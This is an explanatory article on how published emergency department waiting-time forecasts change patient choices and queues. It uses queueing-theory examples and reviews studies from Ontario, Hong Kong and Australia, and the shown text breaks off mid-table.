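# When published waiting-time forecasts change the queues they predict

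## How can a published waiting time change the wait it predicts?

An emergency department (ED) is the hospital unit that treats patients who arrive without an appointment. Hospitals in many countries now publish how long a new arrival can expect to wait there, on a website, an app, a roadside sign or a waiting-room screen. *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation*, by Zou, Zhang and colleagues, mentions examples from Britain's National Health Service, New South Wales in Australia, Alberta in Canada and Inova, a hospital group in Virginia. The published wait is a forecast at some hospitals and a summary of recent waits at others, but patients deciding where to go use it as a forecast in both cases.

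Hospitals publish waits partly to be open and partly in the hope that people with minor complaints will go to a quieter site, which would spread the work more evenly. Patients who act on the published wait change who arrives where and when, and so change the wait it was meant to predict. This effect is called feedback. Its size depends on take-up, the share of patients whose choice depends on the published wait. Park, Ouyang and colleagues estimate in *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* that take-up was only about 2.5% in Hong Kong in 2019. Even a few patients can matter, though, when a hospital is nearly full.

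### Why waits climb near full capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes a department by two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of patients who come per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number the department can treat per hour when it is always busy. Their ratio, λ/μ, is the load. A department that receives 5 patients an hour and can treat 6 has a load of 83%.

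Patients can wait even when the load is below 100%, because they arrive in clumps and some take far longer to treat than others. If a doctor has nothing to do for ten minutes, that time can't be saved for a rush an hour later. The closer the load is to 100%, the less spare capacity the department has to clear a line once it forms.

The simplest model makes this exact. It has one server (think of a single doctor), random arrivals at a steady average rate, treatment times that vary at random around a mean of 1/μ, and patients who go in order of arrival. The mean wait before treatment starts is then

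W = λ/(μ(μ−λ)).

In the long run, the line must grow from n patients to n+1 as often as it shrinks from n+1 to n, so the chance of finding n patients present is (1−ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ is the load. The average number present is therefore ρ/(1−ρ). A newcomer waits while the doctor treats all of them, at 1/μ hours each, so multiplying the average number present by 1/μ gives the formula. At a department that can treat 6 patients an hour, the mean wait is as follows.

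| Arrivals per hour | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes |
| 5.75 | 96% | 230 minutes |

One extra patient every two hours adds 4 minutes to the mean wait when the department is half full and arrivals rise from 3 to 3.5 an hour. It adds an hour when arrivals rise from 5 to 5.5. A few people who change their minds can therefore greatly shorten the wait at a crowded hospital by staying away, or greatly lengthen it at a nearly full one by going there.

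### What hospitals publish

Zou and colleagues compared the methods in common use. Suppose five patients saw a doctor in the past three hours, after waiting 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 minutes, in that order. Four of the methods need only this record, and they give quite different numbers.

| Method | What it computes | Published wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling average | Mean of the recent waits | 50 minutes |
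| Exponential smoothing | Weighted mean that favours the newest waits (here the newest counts for 30%) | 56 minutes |
| 95th percentile | The wait that 95% of recent patients did not exceed | 92 minutes |
| Last patient seen | Wait of the patient who most recently reached a doctor | 100 minutes |

Waits in this record are rising fast, so someone who arrives now will probably wait longer than any of these figures. All four are based on patients who arrived earlier, and even the last patient seen, who waited 100 minutes, joined the line 100 minutes ago.

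Regression and neural networks can start from the present instead. A linear regression gives a weight to each input, such as the number of patients now waiting or the hour of the day, and adds up the results. A neural network passes the inputs through several layers of such sums, which lets it represent effects that are not proportional, like the steep climb in the table above. *Why Hospital ER Wait Times Are Often Wrong* (Xavier, 2017) describes Q-Lasso, a regression method from Stanford. It takes candidate inputs from queueing theory and uses a statistical procedure, the lasso, to keep the ones that predict best. The number of nurses on duty was mostly irrelevant, apparently because hospitals already schedule staff by the hour of day. In data from four hospitals, Q-Lasso cut the margin of error by as much as 33%, but it was still off by between 17 minutes and an hour. The most common existing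 method was off by as much as an hour and a half much of the time at the San Mateo Medical Center in California. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, gave the basic reason for such errors: "by the time they arrive, things will have changed."

Hospitals also differ in how they measure and report waits. In *Publishing Wait Times for Emergency Department Care* (2012), the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) complained that some departments posted means and others medians, that some updated every two minutes and others every hour, and that the clock might stop when a patient saw a doctor, a triage nurse (who sorts patients by urgency) or even a greeter. Displays still vary in 2026.

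Hong Kong's Hospital Authority used to publish one emergency waiting time for each public hospital, the 95th percentile of waits over the past three hours, updated every 15 minutes. Zou and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat this as the current system, but the Authority has replaced it. The Standard, in *Hospital Authority revamps AE waiting time system to show category based estimates*, reported a page with five urgency categories and two times, one by which half of the patients see a doctor and one by which most do. At one hospital in Tai Po, "urgent" patients could expect 14 minutes on the first measure and 56 on the second. The page also shows a light-bulb symbol as a warning when a department has many patients in the top two categories. The change probably dates from October 2025, since the Authority's *Accident and Emergency Waiting Time* data feed, which still updates every 15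 minutes, moved to a revised format on the 13th of that month. Waits can differ greatly between hospitals. On one night after a fee rise took effect on 1 January 2026, less urgent patients faced three hours at Pok Oi Hospital and eleven at North District Hospital, according to The Standard's *HK public hospital AE waits up to 11 hours despite fee rise*.

The Niagara region of Ontario moved in the opposite direction, from a forecast to a summary of recent waits. Its hospital system launched a public display on 27 October 2015 (Niagara Health, *Current Emergency Department, Urgent Care wait times now posted on NHS website*, 2015). The display covered three EDs and two urgent care sites, which are smaller units for less serious cases. In 2017–2019, according to Strobel's *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (2023), a private company's machine-learning model forecast the 90th-percentile wait at each site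 every six minutes, and the public saw the result in 30-minute blocks, with a minimum of 30 minutes. By 2026, Niagara Health's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gave the posted wait as the average over the last six hours, updated every five minutes (Niagara Health's *Understanding wait times* gives 20 minutes). Even with frequent updates, a six-hour average responds slowly when a site fills up suddenly, because patients who walked straight in five hours ago still pull the figure down.

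In the United States, HCA Florida Healthcare's *Atención de emergencia* page defines its posted wait as a four-hour rolling average of the time to see a qualified medical professional, updated every 30 minutes. Orlando Health updates its waits every five minutes. At 10:55 p.m. on 26 February 2026, its page listed 104 minutes for Health Central Hospital and 8 minutes for Dr. P. Phillips Hospital, a gap that might make a person drive further. UF Health in Jacksonville's *Urgent care and ER wait times* page gives 90-day averages that are updated once a month, so patients cannot use it to find which hospital is emptier on a given night.

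The public can get actual forecasts, though not always from the hospital. ERstat's *St Catharines ER Wait Times*, a third-party page, forecasts the wait at the Niagara hospital in St. Catharines for each of the next 12 hours. One evening in 2026, the forecast wait fell from eight hours at 9 p.m. to four at 7 a.m., and the page included advice to use the forecast to time a non-urgent visit.

### From the screen to the queue and back

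The loop has seven steps.

1. The hospital's software computes a figure, from the waits of recent patients or from the present state of the department.
2. The website displays it. Until the next update, everyone who looks sees the same number.
3. Some people who need care compare sites and choose. In the simulation by Zou and colleagues, a patient who uses the display adds the travel time to the published wait and picks the smallest total, while everyone else goes to the nearest ED. Ambulance crews follow their own rules and ignore the display.
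4. The patients travel. In Hong Kong the nearest ED was 2.7 km away on average and the second-nearest 7.8 km, by the figures of Park and colleagues, so switching takes time.
5. They arrive, and a nurse assesses how urgent each case is.
6. The queues are now different from what they would have been. Every extra patient at one site adds work ahead of later arrivals of the same or lower urgency, and every patient who stayed away from another site removes some.
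7. The software computes a new figure from the changed queues, and the loop returns to the second step.

The last step is slower when the hospital publishes a rolling average, because new patients' waits do not enter the average until they see a doctor. A model that counts the people now waiting reflects new arrivals at once.

Patients who switch sites take work from one queue and add it to another, so both published figures become wrong. Others postpone the visit, which moves work to a later hour, often at the same hospital. Some don't come at all and see a family doctor, or nobody. Niagara Health's explainer encourages people with minor problems to consider the alternatives. Strobel (2024) found that, within three hours, an extra 30 minutes of displayed wait reduced the number of patients waiting by 15% at Niagara's urgent care sites and by 2% at its EDs. ACEP worried that patients with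 time-critical illness might delay care or bypass a closer ED, and Niagara Health's *Setting the record straight on emergency department wait times* (2026) carried a warning that outdated figures in circulation could discourage people who need care.

Patients can also react after they register, by going home before seeing a doctor, which hospitals record as "left without being seen" (LWBS). At the three public EDs on Hong Kong Island, 2.74% of patients did so in 2019. A published wait can raise or lower this rate. Some patients leave because they overestimate the wait, and a screen showing a shorter one might keep them from leaving, while a screen showing a five-hour wait might lead others to leave.

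Hospitals are a little ambivalent about patients using published waits to choose an emergency department (ED). Niagara launched its display to help people "make more informed decisions about their care", but Niagara Health notes on the live page that the figures are not a recommendation to choose a different ED. Even so, a person who compares two posted waits and drives to the ED with the shorter one changes the queues being predicted.

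### Two hospitals and ten patients an hour

In a small example, ten patients an hour need care in a town with two hospitals, A and B. Out of habit, 5.5 of them go to A and 4.5 to B. Each hospital can treat 6 an hour. By the formula, the mean wait is 5.5/(6 × 0.5) = 1.83 hours, or 110 minutes, at A and 4.5/(6 × 1.5) = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes, at B. On average, a newcomer finds 11 patients ahead at A and 3 at B.

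The case for publishing waiting times is strong. If half a patient an hour moved from hospital A to hospital B, the mean wait over all patients would fall from 74 minutes to 50, and would be the same at both hospitals.

The town publishes the two waits, 110 minutes at A and 30 minutes at B. Before publication, 5.5 patients an hour go to A and 4.5 go to B, so the odds of choosing A, meaning the number of patients who go to A for each one who goes to B, are 5.5/4.5 = 1.22. Suppose these odds fall by a factor of e (about 2.72) for each hour by which A's published wait exceeds B's. The gap is 80 minutes, or 1.33 hours, so the odds fall by a factor of e^1.33 = 3.79, to 1.22/3.79 = 0.32. Out of ten patients an hour, about 2.4 now go to A and 7.6 go to B.

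B can treat 6 patients an hour but now receives about 7.6, so its queue keeps growing and has no long-run average. The formula no longer applies there (it returns a negative wait). At ten minutes of work per patient, B's wait rises by roughly 16 minutes every hour, while A's line shrinks by about 3.6 patients an hour. If both start from their averages, the lines are equal after an hour and a half, with a wait of about 54 minutes at each, which is close to the best outcome available. But if the website still shows 110 and 30 minutes, patients keep choosing B, and after three hours A is almost empty while a newcomer at B waits about 77 minutes. The effect of publishing waiting times therefore depends heavily on the information delay, which is how old the figures are when patients act on them.

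Both forecasts were accurate when the town published them, but people's responses made them wrong. Patients went to B for its short wait, which made the wait there longer, and avoided A, which made the wait there shorter. ACEP described the first effect in 2012, when it warned that a department that advertises a short wait can draw more patients than it can handle and then miss the time it promised. Forecasts can also shift patients between hours. If enough people in St. Catharines put off their visit from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. because of the four-hour forecast, the wait at 7 a.m. will be longer than four hours.

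A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, coming true because people act on it. Suppose the town had published 55 minutes for A and 45 for B, forecasts that would have looked badly wrong against the old records. The ten-minute gap would have shifted the odds just enough to send 5.1 patients an hour to A and 4.9 to B, and at those rates the mean waits would have settled at about 55 and 45 minutes.

The example exaggerates mainly by assuming that every patient reads the figures and weighs them. If only one in ten did so and the rest kept to their habits, publishing 110 and 30 would send about 5.2 patients an hour to A and 4.8 to B. Both hospitals would stay within capacity and the crowding at A would ease. The factor of e is also an assumption, made to simplify the arithmetic, and the rule ignores how far each patient lives from each hospital.

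Another simplification is that the example treats patients in order of arrival, while real departments treat the sickest first. In Hong Kong in 2019, the average wait was 7 minutes for patients in the second most urgent of the five categories, 26 in the third, 117 in the fourth and 129 in the fifth. A crowd of people with sprained ankles at B would hardly delay someone with chest pain, but it would delay others with sprained ankles, who are the most likely to have consulted the website. The example also leaves out ambulances, which brought 28.5% of Hong Kong's patients. Zou and colleagues include ambulances and travel times but, like the example, model each ED as a single first-come, first-served line, which they list as a limitation.

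The formula also gives a long-run average, which a hospital as busy as A would reach only after days of constant arrivals. Real arrivals rise and fall within each day, so A's wait on a given evening might be 20 minutes or four hours without anything unusual happening. The figures of 110 and 30 are typical starting values. The hour-by-hour count of patients arriving and treated still applies on a real evening, and it is enough to show that B fills up.

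## How many patients act on published waits, and which ones?

Real patients pay much less attention to published waits than those in the example of the town with two hospitals, who all read them. In both London, Ontario, and Hong Kong, researchers estimated that only 2–3% of walk-in patients chose their ED by the published wait. Those few seem to react strongly, and in Hong Kong they were more likely to be young and to have less urgent complaints. In Niagara, long published waits drove away a much larger share of patients from small urgent care sites than from full EDs. The evidence is weakest for the most worrying finding, that very long published waits also keep seriously ill people away.

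### What patients report

London, Ontario, has two adult EDs, University Hospital and Victoria Hospital, which are 8.5 km apart and staffed by the same doctors. In February 2009 the hospitals began to publish average waiting times on a website, updated once a day. Yip, McLeod and colleagues, in *Influence of publicly available online wait time data on emergency department choice*, surveyed 1,211 adults in Victoria's waiting room in April and May 2010. Canada, like Hong Kong, has five triage levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The survey included only patients at levels 3 to 5 and left out those who came by ambulance.

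Only 109 of the 1,211 patients (9%) knew that the website existed. Just 21 (2%) gave it as their main reason for choosing Victoria, while half gave distance or convenience. Slightly more people relied on their own past experience of short waits (3%) than on the website. When asked, 45% said they would use the figures if they knew about them. About a third would switch hospitals for a difference of up to an hour, and another third would want a difference of one to two hours.

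The gap between 2% and 45% exists partly because nobody had advertised the website. But only about 19% of the patients who knew about it had used it to choose. Take-up may have been lower than that even if everyone had known, because people who had already found the website were probably keener on it than average.

The survey took place at one hospital, so it missed anyone who had read the website and gone to University Hospital instead. The website showed the previous day's average time from arrival to discharge, a poor guide to current waits that patients might reasonably ignore. Compared with people under 40, the odds of being willing to use the figures were 35% lower among those aged 40 to 59 and 37% lower among those aged 60 and over.

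### What changed after publication

Xie and Youash (2011), in *The effects of publishing emergency department wait time on patient utilization patterns*, looked for the same website's effect in hospital records. For almost 70,000 visits from the six months before waits were published and the six months after, they worked out which of the two EDs had the shorter wait. They then tested whether the quicker ED attracted more patients after publication than before. They concluded that it did, and that very long waits became rarer.

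The paper's tables do not support this. When University Hospital was the quicker of the two, the odds that a patient chose Victoria were 9% lower after publication than before, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. When Victoria was quicker, the odds of choosing it were 1% lower, although they should have risen if patients were acting on the published waits. Neither change is statistically significant. The 95th percentile of waits fell according to the text, but in the table it rose at both hospitals, from 270 to 287 minutes at University Hospital and from 260 to 266 at Victoria. The share of very long waits did fall, from about 13% to under 10% at both, although the text defines "very long" as over four hours and the table as over two. The first period was mostly autumn and winter and the second was spring and summer, so the season could explain a change of this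 size. Zou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that informed patients can help balance the load, which seems a stronger conclusion than the results support.

Xie and Youash also counted 18 to 39 visits a day to the website in June 2010, and inferred that 10–20% of patients were using it. Going by the survey a few weeks earlier, the share was about 2%. Some people visit the site more than once, and some check it and then stay at home, so website traffic is a poor measure of take-up.

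Hamilton, another Ontario city, provides better evidence. Strobel, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Do Patients Respond to Posted Emergency Department Wait Times*, counted new arrivals at each site every 15 minutes, before and after the city opened a public website. They then compared each site's posted wait with arrivals over the next hour, both there and at the other sites. In models that assumed a steady effect per minute, the changes were modest. In models that let the effect vary with the length of the wait, an extra 60 minutes was associated with 10% fewer arrivals in the next hour, and the association was larger at community hospitals and urgent care centres. When one site's wait rose, the other sites received more patients, as one would expect if people were switching. These patterns seemed to occur only when waits were very long.

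One reason for caution is that waits and arrivals follow a daily rhythm. A queue usually peaks after the rush that caused it has begun to ease, so a long wait tends to come just before a quieter hour even if nobody checks the published waits. Comparing arrivals with those before publication helps to separate this rhythm from patients' responses to the published waits, but other things may have changed in Hamilton at the same time.

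Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019) studied networks of US hospitals in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*. If patients switch to hospitals with shorter published waits, the waits at neighbouring hospitals should rise and fall together more closely, which the paper calls coordination. They found evidence that patients consider published waits when choosing a hospital, and that this can increase coordination. Coordination can show that some patients respond, but it doesn't measure well how many do, and a wave of flu also fills neighbouring EDs at the same time. They also found signs that waits in some US networks swing back and forth. That would need a good many patients to react, so take-up there may have been higher than in London.

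### Two equally busy sites with different displays

These comparisons all share a problem because published waits are long when hospitals are busy, and busy evenings differ from quiet ones in many ways besides the published wait. *Who responds to longer wait times?* (Strobel, 2024) avoided this problem by using a quirk in Niagara's display.

The software forecast waits to the minute, and that display grouped them into 30-minute blocks. For example, a forecast of 30 to 56 minutes appeared as 30, and one of 57 to 86 minutes appeared as 60. Two sites with forecasts of 56 and 58 minutes are almost equally busy, but the website shows 30 minutes for the first and 60 for the second. Which side of the cut-off a forecast near it falls on is mostly luck, so if patient numbers at the two sites then diverge, the display is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

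Strobel described the procedure in the 2023 preprint. The analysis compared forecasts in the three minutes below each cut-off with forecasts in the three minutes above it, at nine cut-offs between 30 minutes and five hours. For every five-minute step h, up to three hours later, Strobel fitted a separate regression:

The regression compares the number of patients waiting at time t+h when the forecast at time t was just above a cut-off with the number waiting when it was just below. The coefficient ψₕ is the difference between the two, after adjusting for the controls.

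The regression controls for the site, the cut-off and the number of people waiting over the previous 70 minutes. The coefficient ψₕ is the effect, after h steps, of publishing a wait half an hour longer. The region suits the method because the nearest alternative outside it is 45 minutes away by road or across the US border.

As a result, the number of people waiting fell within three hours by 15% at urgent care sites and 2% at full EDs. Few people were waiting to begin with, so in the preprint these falls came to about 0.4 of a patient at an urgent care site, which typically had two or three people waiting, and 0.1 of a patient at a full ED. Most of the effect appeared within 90 minutes.

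The queue shrank mainly among less sick patients. The preprint reports that, 90 minutes after the display, the number waiting at urgent care sites was 7.5% lower at triage level 3, 19.7% lower at level 4 and 25% lower at level 5. Levels 1 and 2, the most urgent, showed no significant change. This suggests that patients have at least a crude sense of how ill they are.

Strobel found that sicker patients also stayed away when the displayed wait was very long. The preprint measures this with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of patients waiting divided by the percentage change in the displayed wait. Going from 120 to 150 minutes is a 25% increase, so if the number waiting fell by 4%, the elasticity would be −0.16. For waits under 210 minutes, the estimates were between −0.1 and −0.2. At about 240 minutes, they reached −0.5 for levels 3 to 5 and −2 for levels 1 and 2. Taken literally,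 an elasticity of −2 means that displaying a wait of four and a half hours instead of four reduces the number of the most urgent patients waiting by a quarter.

That last number is weak evidence because it rests on fewer than a thousand forecasts on each side of the cut-off, compared with several thousand at two hours. It also covers only the three full EDs, since the display at urgent care sites stopped at 180 minutes. Strobel left out the highest cut-off, between 270 and 300 minutes, where the longer display led to *more* patients waiting. The explanation given is that triage runs late in a chaotic department, so patients appear in the records after a delay. This is plausible, but leaving out the contrary result makes the pattern at long waits look more consistent than it was. The published article still concludes that very long waits deter sicker patients too.

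The study has other weaknesses. The software produced more forecasts just above the cut-offs than just below them (5,089 against 852 at the first cut-off), and the forecasting company's staff could not explain why. If the cause was related to how busy a site was, the two groups were not quite alike. Waiting-room screens showed the same figures as the website, so the 15% may include both people who never came and people who came, saw the screen and left. The records also do not show whether those people then saw a family doctor, went outside the region for care or got no care.

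### How far people will travel to save an hour

The Niagara estimates measure the size of the queue, not the share of people who consult the display. Park and colleagues estimated that share for Hong Kong from more than 1.3 million visits to 17 public EDs, using walk-in patients at triage levels 3 to 5.

Their method starts from where each patient lived and which ED the patient chose. In the preprint, Park and colleagues listed the five EDs nearest to the patient's home district and looked up the wait on display at each about half an hour before the patient registered. They then gave every ED a score:

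V = β₁ × (published wait) + β₂ × (distance) + (a constant for that hospital) + (a penalty for crossing the harbour).

The probability that the patient goes to hospital j is e^(Vⱼ) divided by the sum of e^V over all five hospitals. If β₁ is negative, a longer published wait makes a hospital less likely to be chosen. The model has two types of patient. For one type, β₁ is estimated from the data, and for the other it is zero because those patients do not know or do not care about the figures. Nobody can observe a patient's type, so the software finds the mix of types and the coefficients that make the recorded choices most likely. The probability that a patient uses the figures can vary with age and part of the city.

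In the published version, 3.1% of patients used the published waits, and they would travel an extra 4.8 km (the ratio β₁/β₂) to save an hour of waiting. The preprint had 2.5% and 6.8 km. The second-nearest ED was on average 5.1 km farther than the nearest, so a typical user would go there if the wait were a little over an hour shorter. The 3.1% is a share of the visits in the study, which were about 64% of all ED visits that year. Users were closer to 2% of all visits.

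By triage level, the preprint's estimates are as follows.

| Triage level | Users of the published wait | Extra distance to save an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (urgent) | 0.8% | 12.3 km |
| 4 (semi-urgent) | 3.1% | 4.6 km |
| 5 (non-urgent) | 4.8% | 3.5 km |

Urgent patients seem less likely to use the figures but more determined when they do, as the published article also concludes. The first claim is safer than the second. When Park and colleagues pooled the three levels and assumed that whether a person uses the figures doesn't depend on how urgent the visit is, the distances became 1.9, 4.4 and 4.5 km, which reversed the order. In both versions urgent patients react less as a group, but in one a few of them react strongly and in the other a larger number react weakly.

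Age was the strongest predictor in the model. Among semi-urgent patients, the preprint's coefficients imply that the odds of being a user were about 20 times higher for people in their twenties than for people aged 70 or over. People in Kowloon were less likely to be users than people on Hong Kong Island or in the New Territories.

Users react more strongly to published waits than the town example assumed. Each extra hour of displayed wait divides a semi-urgent (level 4) user's odds of choosing a hospital by about 6, compared with 2.72 in the example. Across all semi-urgent patients, however, the effect is close to zero. When the researchers fitted a simpler model with only one type of patient, they found that the average level 4 walk-in patient would travel about 70 metres to save an hour.

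Some of the assumptions could bias these results. In the model, everyone who feels ill goes to some ED, so it cannot detect people who see a long wait and stay at home. Patients may also have set out from work rather than from their home district. Published waits did not vary at random either. If something draws extra patients to a hospital one evening, its queue and published wait both grow, which would make patients look less put off by long waits than they are. Because most patients appear in the data only once, the split into users and non-users depends heavily on the form of the model. A version with three types of patient gave similar results, with about 0.5% willing to travel some 20 km or more to save an hour.

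Take-up may also have been low because the display was not very useful. In 2019 it gave one time per hospital for all patients from urgent to non-urgent, in nine steps from "around 1 hour" to "over 8 hours". The website labelled this a "reference" time, with no explanation of how the Hospital Authority calculated it. Hong Kong's newer page, with separate times for each urgency category, might attract more users or different ones. Zou and colleagues also relied on the 2019 data and treated real take-up as negligible when they checked their simulation against hospital records.

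### People already in the waiting room

Waits also influence patients after they register, whether or not the waits are published. Sivey (2016), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, measured this in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, in 2008–2010, when patients there had no real-time figures for comparing hospitals. Sivey isolated the effect of a longer wait on low-urgency patients by using the arrivals of patients with life-threatening conditions, who take doctors and nurses away from everyone else. These patients arrive less than once a day at the average hospital, and their arrivals are unrelated to how many people have minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

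The elasticity was about −0.25, so a 20% shorter wait (about 10 minutes) would lead to 5% more low-urgency patients receiving treatment. Nearly all of the change came from people who registered and then left without being seen. The effect was weaker at weekends and outside office hours, when few family doctors were open. The Niagara estimates for ordinary waits are a little smaller, at −0.1 to −0.2, but the two are not strictly comparable because the Australian patients were experiencing the wait, while many of the Niagara patients were only reading about it.

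People in a waiting room can also see the queue for themselves. Batt and Terwiesch (2015), in *Waiting Patiently*, found that seeing one more person in the queue raised the probability of leaving as much as 25 extra minutes of waiting did, and seeing one more person arrive raised it as much as 5 extra minutes did. Patients also reacted when others went ahead of them. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a wait shown on a screen will influence patients more than what they see around them.

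A forecast can also change how people feel about the wait. Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, built a machine-learning forecast into an urban ED's records system and tested it in a field experiment. Some patients received the median forecast, which about half of waits should exceed. Others received the 70th percentile, which about three in ten should exceed, or the 90th. The median forecast had no effect on satisfaction, while the other two raised it, the 70th percentile most. The researchers suggest that patients treat the forecast as a promise, so a wait longer than the forecast annoys them more than a shorter one pleases them, but that a very high forecast disheartens them from the start.

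This evidence is about satisfaction and does not settle whether more patients stay. It does give hospitals a reason to overstate waits a little to patients who have already arrived, but on a public website the same overstatement would send some people elsewhere. Westphal, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Abandonment and Improving Attitudes in Emergency Departments*, argue that ED patients also know too little about the tests and procedures ahead of them, and propose giving them personalised information about the process along with the expected delay.

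### Why the estimates differ

The main results look far apart when they stand side by side.

| Place | What the public saw | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Ontario (survey) | Yesterday's average length of visit | Patients who chose mainly by the website | 2% |
| London, Ontario (records) | The same | Change in choice of ED | No clear effect |
| Hamilton | Estimated wait at each site | Arrivals in the next hour | 10% fewer per extra hour |
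| Niagara | Forecast in 30-minute blocks | People waiting, up to three hours later | 15% fewer at urgent care sites and 2% fewer at EDs, per extra half hour |
| Hong Kong | 95th percentile of recent waits | Walk-in patients whose choice depended on the figure | 3.1% |

Some of the gap comes from the units. Hong Kong's 3.1% is a share of people, while the Hamilton and Niagara results measure how much a crowd changes when the display changes by a given amount. That 3.1% could react very strongly or hardly at all, so take-up only sets a ceiling on the crowd's response. If 3% of a hospital's patients use the display, a long posted wait can keep away at most 3% of all its patients.

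Niagara's 15% refers to the number of people waiting, not to arrivals, so it does not necessarily break that ceiling. The number waiting changes by a much larger percentage than arrivals do, for the same reason that waits climb near full capacity. In the single-server model, at a load of 75%, a 3% fall in arrivals eventually leaves about 14% fewer people in the queue. The comparison is rough because that is a long-run effect and Strobel looked only three hours ahead. The extra half hour also stayed on the screen only until the forecast changed, so only some of the patients who arrived in those three hours could have seen it. Both points suggest that take-up at Niagara's urgent care sites was higher than 3%, though the study does not give a figure.

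The studies also differ in which responses they can detect. Park and colleagues count people in Hong Kong who go to a different ED. Strobel's Niagara estimate also includes people who stayed at home, saw a family doctor or walked out. The Hamilton researchers tracked arrivals at each site, so they could see that some patients went elsewhere in the city. The Hamilton and Hong Kong studies are therefore more useful for judging whether publishing waits will shift patients to a neighbouring hospital, and the Niagara study for judging whether fewer people will come at all.

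The share of patients who act on published waits also depends on their circumstances. Small urgent care sites probably lose patients more easily, because someone with a minor problem can often wait until morning. A person in Hong Kong who leaves the nearest ED for the next one travels 5 km further and faces a similar queue. The displays also varied in quality, and a forecast updated every six minutes deserves more attention than yesterday's average. Most of the evidence is old, with data from 2008–2010 in London, 2017–2019 in Niagara and 2019 in Hong Kong.

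### Why an effect on waits is harder to show

Most of these studies show that patients choose differently when waits are published, or that fewer patients are waiting, but hardly any show that publishing made waits shorter. Park and colleagues measured patients' choices from records but had to simulate how different displays would affect waits.

Every patient makes a separate choice, so a year of records from Hong Kong gives more than a million observations of choices. The records provide far less independent evidence about waits at the 17 hospitals, because patients at the same hospital share a queue, and a queue that is long at seven o'clock will probably still be long at eight.

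If patients in the town example behaved like Hong Kong's, 3.1% would use the website, and each extra hour on display would divide a user's odds of choosing a hospital by 6. With 110 minutes on display at hospital A and 30 at B, about one patient every seven hours would move from A to B. By the formula, even this small flow would eventually cut the mean wait at A from 110 minutes to about 84. In the same model, chance alone typically puts the six-month average wait at A about 17 minutes away from its true mean. If a researcher compares six months before publication with six months after, as Xie and Youash did, the typical chance error in the difference is about 20 minutes, so the researcher could easily mistake a real fall of 26 minutes for chance.

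Actual EDs are less erratic than this in one respect, because many clear most of their queue overnight and a bad evening does not lengthen waits for the rest of the week. But flu, staff shortages and full wards also lengthen waits, and the increase is often larger than any reduction that 3% of patients could produce. In London the average wait rose by 8 to 10 minutes after the website opened, but the rise was not statistically significant and could have had many causes.

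Feedback makes the measurement even harder. If patients moved away from long published waits until two hospitals were about equally busy, the records would show similar waits and few patients with a reason to switch. The records would look much the same if the hospitals had been similar all along. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs an independent source of variation, such as Niagara's rounding or a display that opens in one city and not in another.

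## Can a forecast that patients act on still come true?

A forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for patients' reaction to it. In the town with two hospitals, the forecasts of 55 and 45 minutes did not match the old records but came true once patients had read them. A forecast that is still correct after patients have seen it and reacted is called self-consistent. One normally exists as long as patients respond gradually and not all at the same threshold. But a correct forecast isn't always the best one to publish, and in some queueing models accurate information leaves people worse off than no information.

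### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Take a single hospital that publishes a wait of w. Some patients read it and go elsewhere, and the queue settles at an average wait that depends on what the hospital published. Call that average W(w). The forecast is self-consistent if

W(w) = w.

Mathematicians call such a w a fixed point of the function W.

If the hospital publishes a wait of zero, everyone comes, so the real wait is longer than zero. As the hospital raises the published figure, fewer people come and the real wait falls, until the published figure is the longer of the two. If the real wait W(w) changes without jumps as the published figure w rises, the two must be equal at some point. They can be equal only once, because the published figure keeps rising while the real wait keeps falling.

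If patients' response to the forecast has jumps, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose everyone avoids the hospital when the published wait exceeds 60 minutes, and the real wait is 90 minutes if they come and 20 if they don't. Publishing 60 minutes or less leads to a 90-minute wait, and publishing anything higher leads to a 20-minute wait, so no published figure comes true. Real patients differ in how long they will wait, which smooths out the response. A display can bring the jumps back, as Niagara's did by rounding forecasts to 30-minute blocks, but the jumps stay small if few patients react.

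Only one forecast can come true because patients avoid crowds. In *To Queue or Not to Queue*, a survey of how self-interested customers behave in queues, Hassin and Haviv distinguish between situations where people prefer to do the opposite of everyone else and those where they prefer to follow. When people avoid crowds, there is at most one equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their choice, but there can be several when people follow crowds. If patients took a long queue as a sign of a good hospital, several different forecasts might each come true.

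With more hospitals, w becomes a list of waits. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the many-dimensional version of the argument above, still guarantees a solution if the response is continuous and the waits have an upper limit. The solution is still unique if patients choose by the rule from the town example and each hospital's wait depends only on its own arrivals. If two different lists both came true, the hospital whose wait rose most from the first list to the second would have become less attractive compared with the others. It couldn't have gained patients, so its wait couldn't have risen, which is a contradiction. For identical queues and no habits, *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (Novitzky, Pender and colleagues, 2019) proves that the only equilibrium is an equal split, although the queues swing around it indefinitely if the information is too old.

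### Solving the example of the two hospitals

Let a and b be the numbers of patients, out of the town's ten an hour, who go to hospitals A and B. If the published waits are also the real ones, the rule by which these patients choose and the formula for the mean wait together give, with waits in hours,

a/b = 1.22 × e^−(W_A − W_B), with W_A = a/(6(6−a)), W_B = b/(6(6−b)) and a + b = 10.

No simple formula gives a, but trial and error finds it quickly. Only the gap between the published waits affects the choice, so the table below shows what would follow in the long run from a given published gap.

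| Published gap (A longer by) | Patients per hour at A and B | Real wait at A | Real wait at B | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5.5 and 4.5 | 110 minutes | 30 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.3 and 4.7 | 75 minutes | 36 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5.1 and 4.9 | 56 minutes | 45 minutes | 51 minutes |
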